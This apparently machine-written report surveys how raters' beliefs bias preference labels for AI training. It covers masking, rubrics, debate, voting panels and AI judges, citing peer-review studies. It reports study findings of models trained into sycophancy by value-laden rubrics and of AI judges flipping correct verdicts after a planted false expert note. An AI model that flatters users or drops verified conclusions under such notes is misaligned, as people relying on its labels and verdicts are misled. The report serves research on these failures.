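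Anonymity can also reduce favoritism. Kanu Okike and colleagues sent the same mock manuscript to 119 reviewers for an orthopedic journal, half of whom saw the authors' names. The authors' prestige swayed reviewers, Henry wrote in the news report *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*. In a trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*, anonymity reduced the advantage of authors from richer or English-speaking countries but had no effect on differences between men and women, the magazine Lab Manager reported.

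UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* summarizes a field study in which anonymous review narrowed the gap for Asian first authors, but women and early-career applicants scored slightly worse under it. Differences between reviewers had by far the largest effect on scores, whether or not reviewers knew who the author was.

Removing names from a paper doesn't hide its conclusion. Mahoney's referees didn't know who had written his manuscript or where the authors worked, yet their average rating of the method depended on which result they read. Similarly, people who rate AI responses often don't know which model wrote each one. This protects against brand loyalty, but it did not stop participants in the study by Stray and colleagues from preferring responses that supported their own side.

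### Covering the answer

The preference-label studies by Sharma, Cheng, Bhattacharjee and their colleagues used labels from raters who could read the whole prompt and both responses, so these studies can't show how much it would help to hide the conclusion or the user's view. The argument for hiding either has to rely on the evidence from peer review and on working through what a rater would see.

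Suppose a user writes that she has campaigned for speed cameras for years and will speak to her town council on Thursday. The town put cameras at the ten intersections that had the most crashes last year, and crashes there have since fallen from 60 to 42. Does this show that the cameras work? A cautious response reads:

> The town chose these intersections because they had just had a bad year. Part of that was probably bad luck, so crashes might have fallen anyway. These numbers alone don't show that the cameras worked. You would also need figures from similar intersections without cameras, which you could ask the council for on Thursday.

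A confident response says that 30% is a big drop, that drivers slow down when they expect a fine, and that the cameras clearly worked. The cautious response is better, but a rater who supports cameras may prefer the confident one. A rater who thinks cameras exist to collect fines may choose the cautious one for equally poor reasons.

To hide the conclusion, the developer covers the fourth sentence of the cautious response and the matching claim in the confident one, then asks the rater which response reasons better. Almost anyone could guess the hidden conclusion from the remaining text about bad luck and missing figures. The last sentence also reveals it, so the developer would have to cover that too, which would remove some useful advice.

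Hiding the conclusion is easier for journals than for people collecting preference labels. A well-run drug trial can come out either way, so its method reveals little about its result, but a good argument usually supports only one conclusion. Even names are hard to hide completely. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* used 1,200 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers of redacted applications could still sometimes guess features of the applicant's identity.

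Hiding the conclusions removes only part of the bias if raters can often guess them. In the invented homework audit, the rater-belief coefficient was 0.37. Suppose raters guess the hidden conclusions correctly in 80% of pairs, guess them the wrong way round in the other 20%, and react to a guess as strongly as to the conclusion itself. The wrong guesses then push their choices in the opposite direction, and the coefficient falls to roughly 0.37 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.22. If they guess correctly 95% of the time, it is still about 0.33. A developer can check how often raters guess correctly by asking them, after they choose, what they think the hidden conclusions were.

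Masking also fails when the answer itself matters. Suppose a parent needs to give a child 250 milligrams of a medicine, and the syrup contains 125 milligrams in every 5 milliliters. A response explains the calculation perfectly but gives the dose as 100 milliliters instead of 10. A rater who can't see the final figure would give this dangerous answer full marks.

One possible remedy is modeled on the two-stage review of registered reports. The rater scores the reasoning, and the software locks that score before showing the conclusion. The rater then judges whether the conclusion is correct and whether it follows from the reasoning. Belief can still affect the judgment of correctness, but the rater can't lower the reasoning score after seeing a conclusion they disbelieve. The developer also gets two labels instead of one and can see which differs between believers and disbelievers.

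### Removing the user's opinion

The developer could instead leave both responses unchanged and edit the prompt. The rater would read only that the town put cameras at its ten worst intersections, that crashes fell from 60 to 42, and that someone wants to know whether this shows the cameras work. A rater who doesn't know the user is a campaigner has less reason to spare her feelings by choosing the confident response.

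The developer then attaches the label to the original prompt for training, and could also attach it to other versions of the prompt, including one from a user who hates speed cameras. A reward model trained on all of these versions would be less likely to learn that the better answer depends on the user's opinion.

Deleting the sentence that states the user's view often won't be enough to hide it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that users can also reveal a stance through the way they frame a question, as when someone asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. No part of that question is neutral, so somebody would have to rewrite it. The response can reveal the user's view too. If it opens with "You're right to be proud of this campaign", the rater can infer what the developer removed.

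The edit can also make a good response look odd. A rater who doesn't know about the council meeting won't understand the advice about Thursday, and may mark down the response that took the user's situation into account. If the developer removes the advice, the rater judges a text that no model wrote. Keeping the meeting and cutting only the years of campaigning would work fairly well in this case. It wouldn't if she had asked for the strongest honest case in favor of cameras, because the task would then be to argue for her view.

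Even a perfect edit would correct only deference to the user. In the homework audit, it would remove the effect of the user's opinion but leave the 18-point gap between believers and disbelievers.

### A rater who didn't write the prompt

A developer can't hide an opinion from the person who typed it, so hiding the user's view requires a separate rater. Using a separate rater might help even if the view isn't hidden, provided the untested author-coupling conjecture is right. That rater would see exactly what the campaigner would have seen, including her history and both full responses, but would have no campaign to defend.

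Giving the pair to a new rater helps only if that rater thinks differently. If nearly all the available raters also support speed cameras, the switch changes little. Mahoney's referees hadn't written the manuscript they judged, but they probably already shared a view of rewards.

A rater who doesn't know the campaigner also has to guess what she needed. She may have wanted an honest check before speaking in public, or just some encouragement. The developer could ask her to write a line about why she is asking, before any responses appear, and pass it to the rater. The rater could learn a good deal from a line like "I need to know what these figures can support" without learning which side she is on.

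### Settling the criteria first

Raters can also change their standards to suit the response they like. Someone who favors a confident response might decide that clarity matters most, then value caution when they favor the more cautious response in the next pair. Registered reports limit the same freedom for researchers by fixing the analysis before they collect data.

In the labeling version, the rater first sees only the campaigner's message and a short list of questions: whether the response considers if crashes would have fallen anyway, whether it identifies the other figures she needs, and whether she could use it on Thursday. The rater then sees both responses in full, and the list can no longer change. A rater who loves speed cameras would have to credit the cautious response on the first two points or plainly misreport what it contains.

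The rater's beliefs can still affect the list of questions. A supporter of cameras might add a question about whether the response explains how cameras slow drivers, and an opponent might ask about revenue from fines. If the developer writes the questions, as in a rubric (a written scoring guide), the developer's beliefs matter instead. A vague question such as "Is it balanced?" leaves raters almost as free as before to judge by their own beliefs.

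Reviewing a plan in advance doesn't guarantee that it is precise either. O'Mahony expected hypotheses to be easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary papers, but found no significant difference. Findley and colleagues worried about researchers who list so many hypotheses that some are bound to succeed. A list of 15 criteria would similarly let raters justify the response they already favor, since it will probably win on several of them. The developer should therefore also set the weight of each criterion in advance.

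People also depart from plans they have agreed to. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of brain-recording studies with preregistered methods, some of them registered reports. Only 15 of the 92 published papers followed every registered detail. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes. Raters with a minute per comparison are unlikely to be more careful, but labeling software can require them to answer each question before it accepts a choice.

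A fixed list will sometimes miss what makes a response good. The cautious response might have warned the campaigner that an opponent on the council could raise the same objection, which is excellent advice that wasn't on the list. Registered reports let authors add analyses they hadn't planned, and raters could similarly have a separate box for merits that weren't listed. The developer could then check whether raters use that box mostly for responses they agree with.

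## Safeguards that change who judges and how

Besides hiding part of an answer from raters, a developer can train them, give them a stricter scoring guide, make them consider the other side, or recruit raters who disagree with each other. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from referees, students and paid participants, and a growing share comes from AI models that act as judges.

### Training reviewers

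In 2004, Sara Schroter and colleagues published a randomized trial of training for reviewers at the *British Medical Journal*. Some reviewers attended a workshop, some worked through a self-taught package, and the rest received no training. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a review of the evidence on grant decisions, reviewers who used the package found more errors and rejected more manuscripts. The workshop led to no significant improvement, and the package's benefit didn't seem to last.

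*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled four randomized trials with 616 reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* and the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Training, mentoring and feedback from editors had no overall effect on the quality of reviews, although the results varied considerably between trials and the estimate was imprecise. The mentoring was fairly extensive. In a four-year program at the *Annals*, new reviewers discussed each of their first three reviews with a senior colleague (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*).

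Training seems to work better when it teaches something narrow. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had 75 public health professors score short descriptions of grant proposals. Those who first watched a video explaining what each score meant spent longer reading the criteria, used the scale more accurately and agreed more with each other. But two reviewers who both disbelieve in ESP could learn the scale perfectly and still give the same low score to a report that supports ESP.

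Training that improves reviews also doesn't necessarily make them fairer. If it taught a referee to find two more errors in papers with unwelcome results but no more in papers with welcome ones, the average review would improve and the bias would get worse. Drummond and Fischhoff's reasoning exercise did make ratings fairer, but their participants read the article immediately afterward. A developer who used the exercise might have to repeat it before every batch of labels if the effect fades.

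### Rubrics and the values written into them

A scoring form affects every judgment and doesn't rely on judges remembering their training. But its wording matters. Mahoney's referees rated method separately, and those ratings still tended to agree with their recommendations. Abramowitz et al. and Koehler found that beliefs affected narrow ratings less than general ones, so "Did the researchers assign the children at random?" is probably a safer question than "How good is the method?"

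A rubric can also introduce its own bias, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in their training experiment. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had an AI model write two rubrics for each, one prioritizing the value and the other its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric penalized responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

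An AI judge then used each rubric to score the answers of a small language model during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Models trained with rubrics that stressed a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics and 37.89% for a neutral judge. About two-thirds of the 2.95-point gap therefore came from the rubrics that stressed the value. The gap had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and was larger still at the end.

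The researchers chose these values for their likely effect. When they used 20 random values instead, the gaps went in both directions, so stressing a value doesn't generally make a model more agreeable.

No human rater used these rubrics, but one who followed the social harmony rubric conscientiously would have had little choice. Even a rater who knows that sugar doesn't make children hyperactive would have to prefer the response listing foods to cut, because the rubric rewards avoiding the correction. Only some raters would lean that way on their own, but the rubric would spread the preference to nearly every label. A developer could catch this with little effort by testing a new rubric on a few dozen pairs in which the user is plainly wrong and only one response corrects the error.

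### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposed that several biases arise because people don't consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Its two experiments tried to correct this, one in how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other in how they check their impressions of someone's personality. A referee might consider the opposite by asking, "Would I have accepted this method if it had produced the other result?"

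Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite those experiments as evidence that considering alternatives can reduce the bias, and adapt the idea to judging AI answers. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, questioned an AI model about it, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. A model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before questioning the model.

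Reading both arguments made people more cautious. After talking to the model, they multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5.0 for people who hadn't read the arguments. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The planned test found no overall benefit. Final answers were right 73% of the time with both arguments and 69% without them, while always accepting the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time. People who read both arguments did worse on a measure of how well their stated probabilities matched the facts.

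One explanation is that the arguments made people doubt the model in general. Recchia and colleagues found no clear sign that the arguments reduced trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. If a model is right three times out of four, people who doubt all its answers equally will benefit when it is wrong, but they risk rejecting the right answers, which are three times as common.

The bias in this experiment was trust in a machine, since few people have strong opinions about Lojban grammar. Raters who grew up hearing that stress causes ulcers might respond differently to an argument that bacteria cause them. Some of the other findings apply more directly to labeling. Telling participants that they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning had no detectable effect. In a second study, people could check an AI model's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers even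 when the answers were wrong. Letting raters use a search engine may therefore also make them more confident in their mistakes.

### Hearing both sides argue

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers developed it to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, hoping that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent can attack it. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

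In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics from 650 candidates to serve as judges. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They answered before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could question the AI systems. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after.

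| Judges | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and skeptics both became about seven points more accurate after hearing a debate. A single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics somewhat more accurate. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was therefore 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptics, though the difference for skeptics could be chance (p = 0.2).

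The judges don't seem to have been especially stubborn. When a single adviser argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched about 60% of the time. Advisers arguing for a wrong answer talked judges out of a correct one in about half the sessions in which they tried. A main benefit of having an opponent in a debate may therefore be to keep judges from giving in to a confident falsehood, which is a different problem from belief-confirming bias.

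Skeptics also began with nearly the same accuracy as mainstream judges. Judges' general outlook evidently did little to predict their accuracy on specific claims, so the experiment may not have tested strong beliefs much.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tied the beliefs more closely to the questions. The researchers wrote 100 questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments and recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The false belief makes the wrong answer sound more plausible.

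Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on their question (p = .028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned one adviser. But the debate group started about ten points lower, so some of its improvement may have occurred because its starting score was low by chance. The researchers split the 507 people among five procedures, so the debate result comes from only part of the sample.

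A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from guessing, so it doesn't show that people had corrected the underlying belief.

To use debate for labels, a developer would have two AI models argue, one for each response in a pair, before the rater chose. In the ulcer example, one would defend the stress answer and the other the bacteria answer. This is slow, since each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, while a typical comparison takes under one. Debate might still make sense for pairs on which raters disagree, and for a sample of unanimous ones in case the raters share a misconception.

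### When opposed raters cancel out

A journal editor can send a paper on ESP to one parapsychologist and one skeptic, so that their biases push the average rating in opposite directions. Preference labels can be balanced in the same way, but balancing has a drawback when beliefs are strong.

Imagine a pair in which the better response supports homework, and raters with no opinion choose it 60% of the time. Believers in homework find it more attractive and disbelievers find it less attractive, by the same amount on the log-odds scale. A panel made up equally of believers and disbelievers would then choose as follows:

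| Effect of belief on the log-odds | Believers choose the better response | Disbelievers choose it | Balanced panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 7% | 52% |

The balanced panel favors neither conclusion in any row, because it would pick the better response just as often if that response opposed homework. But when beliefs are very strong, each camp votes for its own side almost regardless of quality, so the labels are unbiased but almost useless for telling which response is better. A reward model fitted to the last row would learn a score difference of about 0.07 between the two responses, compared with 0.41 from raters who had no opinion.

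The biases also have to be equally strong. If belief shifts disbelievers' log-odds by 2 and believers' by 1, the panel chooses the better response 49% of the time, even with equal numbers on both sides. A developer would need to audit the raters on each issue to get the balance right.

Opposed raters can also both be wrong. Suppose half a panel blames ulcers on spicy food and half blames stress. They split evenly between those two answers, which looks like healthy disagreement. When they compare the stress answer with the correct one, bacteria, those who blame stress might choose stress 80% of the time, while those who blame spicy food have no favorite and choose at random. The stress answer then wins 65% of the votes. By the same reasoning, the spicy-food answer also beats the bacteria answer by 65% to 35%. The panel needed some raters who knew about the bacterium, or who would at least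 look it up.

### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues also used their human data to compare ways of combining judgments. Simple majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before people read the debates and 62.5% afterward. When the researchers gave more weight to people who reported more confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. That was the highest final accuracy of any procedure, but both kinds of vote improved by 19.4 points, so the debates seem to have helped both equally. The researchers calculated these votes from answers they had already collected.

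Under confidence weighting, one person who says 95 out of 100 for the bacteria answer outvotes two people who say 40 each for the stress answer. This helps if confident people are more often right. After the debates, people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Confidence weighting could do harm in labeling, because confidence may also reflect how strongly someone holds a belief. Koehler's students with the strongest beliefs showed the largest agreement effect, and a confidence-weighted vote might have given them the most influence. Before weighting labels this way, a developer should check whether confident labelers are more often right on questions with known answers.

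Group discussion didn't make participants more accurate than reading a debate alone. Some participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Collecting votes separately is also easier and prevents people from following the group.

AI judges sometimes followed the group. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven AI judges and assigned a true general belief to some and a false one to the others. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 formed a panel and didn't have to reach a consensus, a judge who alone was right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong corrected itself only 17.7% of the time. The corresponding figures for minorities in seven-judge panels were 16.5% and 8.6%.

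Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, correct minorities gave way 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels of the same size fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions, so it isn't clear whether the models or the descriptions made the difference. With three judges, the difference between mixed and uniform panels could have been due to chance.

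Requiring a three-judge uniform panel to reach consensus lowered its accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% when most of the judges started with the true belief. Adding judges didn't reliably help any type of panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise found that sampling several verdicts from an AI judge adds little when its errors are correlated. Averaging doesn't remove a belief shared by human raters for the same reason, and copies of one model have more in common than any group of people does.

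### AI judges in place of people

AI models already do much of the judging. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis that flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. An AI judge doesn't get tired and has no career that depends on behaviorism, but it's harder to say whether it has anything like a belief to confirm.

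In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models the materials from four political experiments to test whether the models reason toward the conclusions people want. In one of the original experiments, telling people they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them agree more with their party's position on an energy law. The models' answers did not closely follow the human pattern in any of the four experiments. Their ratings of argument strength also matched people's poorly.

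This doesn't show that the models were neutral, because a model could have a steady lean that doesn't change when someone appeals to party loyalty. Several models also declined to answer so often that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons. The researchers also cite other work in which models assigned a political affiliation or an occupation did show something like motivated reasoning.

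Carro and colleagues found a similar effect when they assigned beliefs to Claude Sonnet 4. After it read a debate, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% if it had been assigned the true belief, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% if it had been assigned the false one. The same debates moved the two versions further apart, much as Lord, Ross and Lepper claimed for their students. The model may only have been following its instructions, which told it to answer from the assigned perspective. Without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%.

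An assigned perspective can also help. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated particular people, including their beliefs about COVID-19, reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge.

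A belief stated in an AI judge's instructions can also sway its verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system had completed a task. After each judge had decided without interference, they added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. All four judges were affected on all five sets of tasks.

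One task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave the work a score of 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the work, with a score of 0.70. The two Claude models in the study followed this pattern in 67–75% of the cases where the note made them change a correct verdict to a wrong one. They investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then overrode it. They were also more likely to change a correct verdict after investigating for longer, so telling such a judge to check more carefully may not help.

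Telling the judge in a note that an error was present swayed it much more than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" swayed it more than "might". On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes that it had succeeded. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it, and they also stopped the judge from accepting notes that would have corrected its mistakes.

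These notes resemble a user's stated view more than a rater's own belief, because they were in the judge's instructions. When a user writes that sugar makes her son hyperactive, her assertion also reaches the model that labels the responses. Brown and colleagues didn't test preference labels, but their results are a reason to remove the user's opinion from an AI judge's prompt where possible, and to phrase rubrics as questions instead of warnings about what the judge will find.

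### Do AI judges mark the method by the result?

Several recent audits keep a paper the same and change something that shouldn't matter. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), an AI reviewer rejected identical papers more often when they carried the name of a less prestigious institution. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated 90 research proposals, sometimes labeled as the judge's own work and sometimes as another author's. The labels affected the ratings, but actual authorship had no significant effect. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) varied only the statement of how the authors had used AI.

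Other work suggests that AI reviewers may not examine methods closely enough for a paper's result to affect their assessment much. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested them on altered versions of nearly 150 full papers and found that they miss faulty logic. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that AI reviewers rate papers higher than human reviewers do, and that the inflation is smaller for papers that people also rated highly. A reviewer that rates nearly every paper highly could show little agreement effect simply because its scores have little room to rise.

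Unlike Mahoney's study, none of these audits changes only the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* gives a reason to expect that such a test would find positive-outcome bias. More than 85% of the published findings that models learn from are positive, so a model may be poor at recognizing an honest failure. The paper presents this bias as an untested hypothesis.

Mahoney's experiment would be easier to run on AI judges than on referees. A researcher could have a model rate the puzzle study with results that favor rewards, then have the same model rate the version with opposite results in a new session, where it would have no memory of the first. The researcher could also assign the beliefs at random, which is impossible with behaviorists or parapsychologists. However, a model that argues like a behaviorist when asked may not weigh evidence the way a behaviorist would.

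The researcher could test for beliefs that the model brings with it by borrowing a technique from *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025). That study had AI judges compare answers to questions on which people disagree, then replaced the full answers with one-word stances such as "yes" and "no". A judge that still prefers one side can't be responding to the quality of the argument. In a crossed design, the researcher could use this preference as the measure of belief and check whether models that lean toward rewards also rate the same method higher when the results favor rewards. The test would need many manuscripts and several unrelated models, because a model tends to repeat its own errors, even over thousands of runs on a single manuscript.
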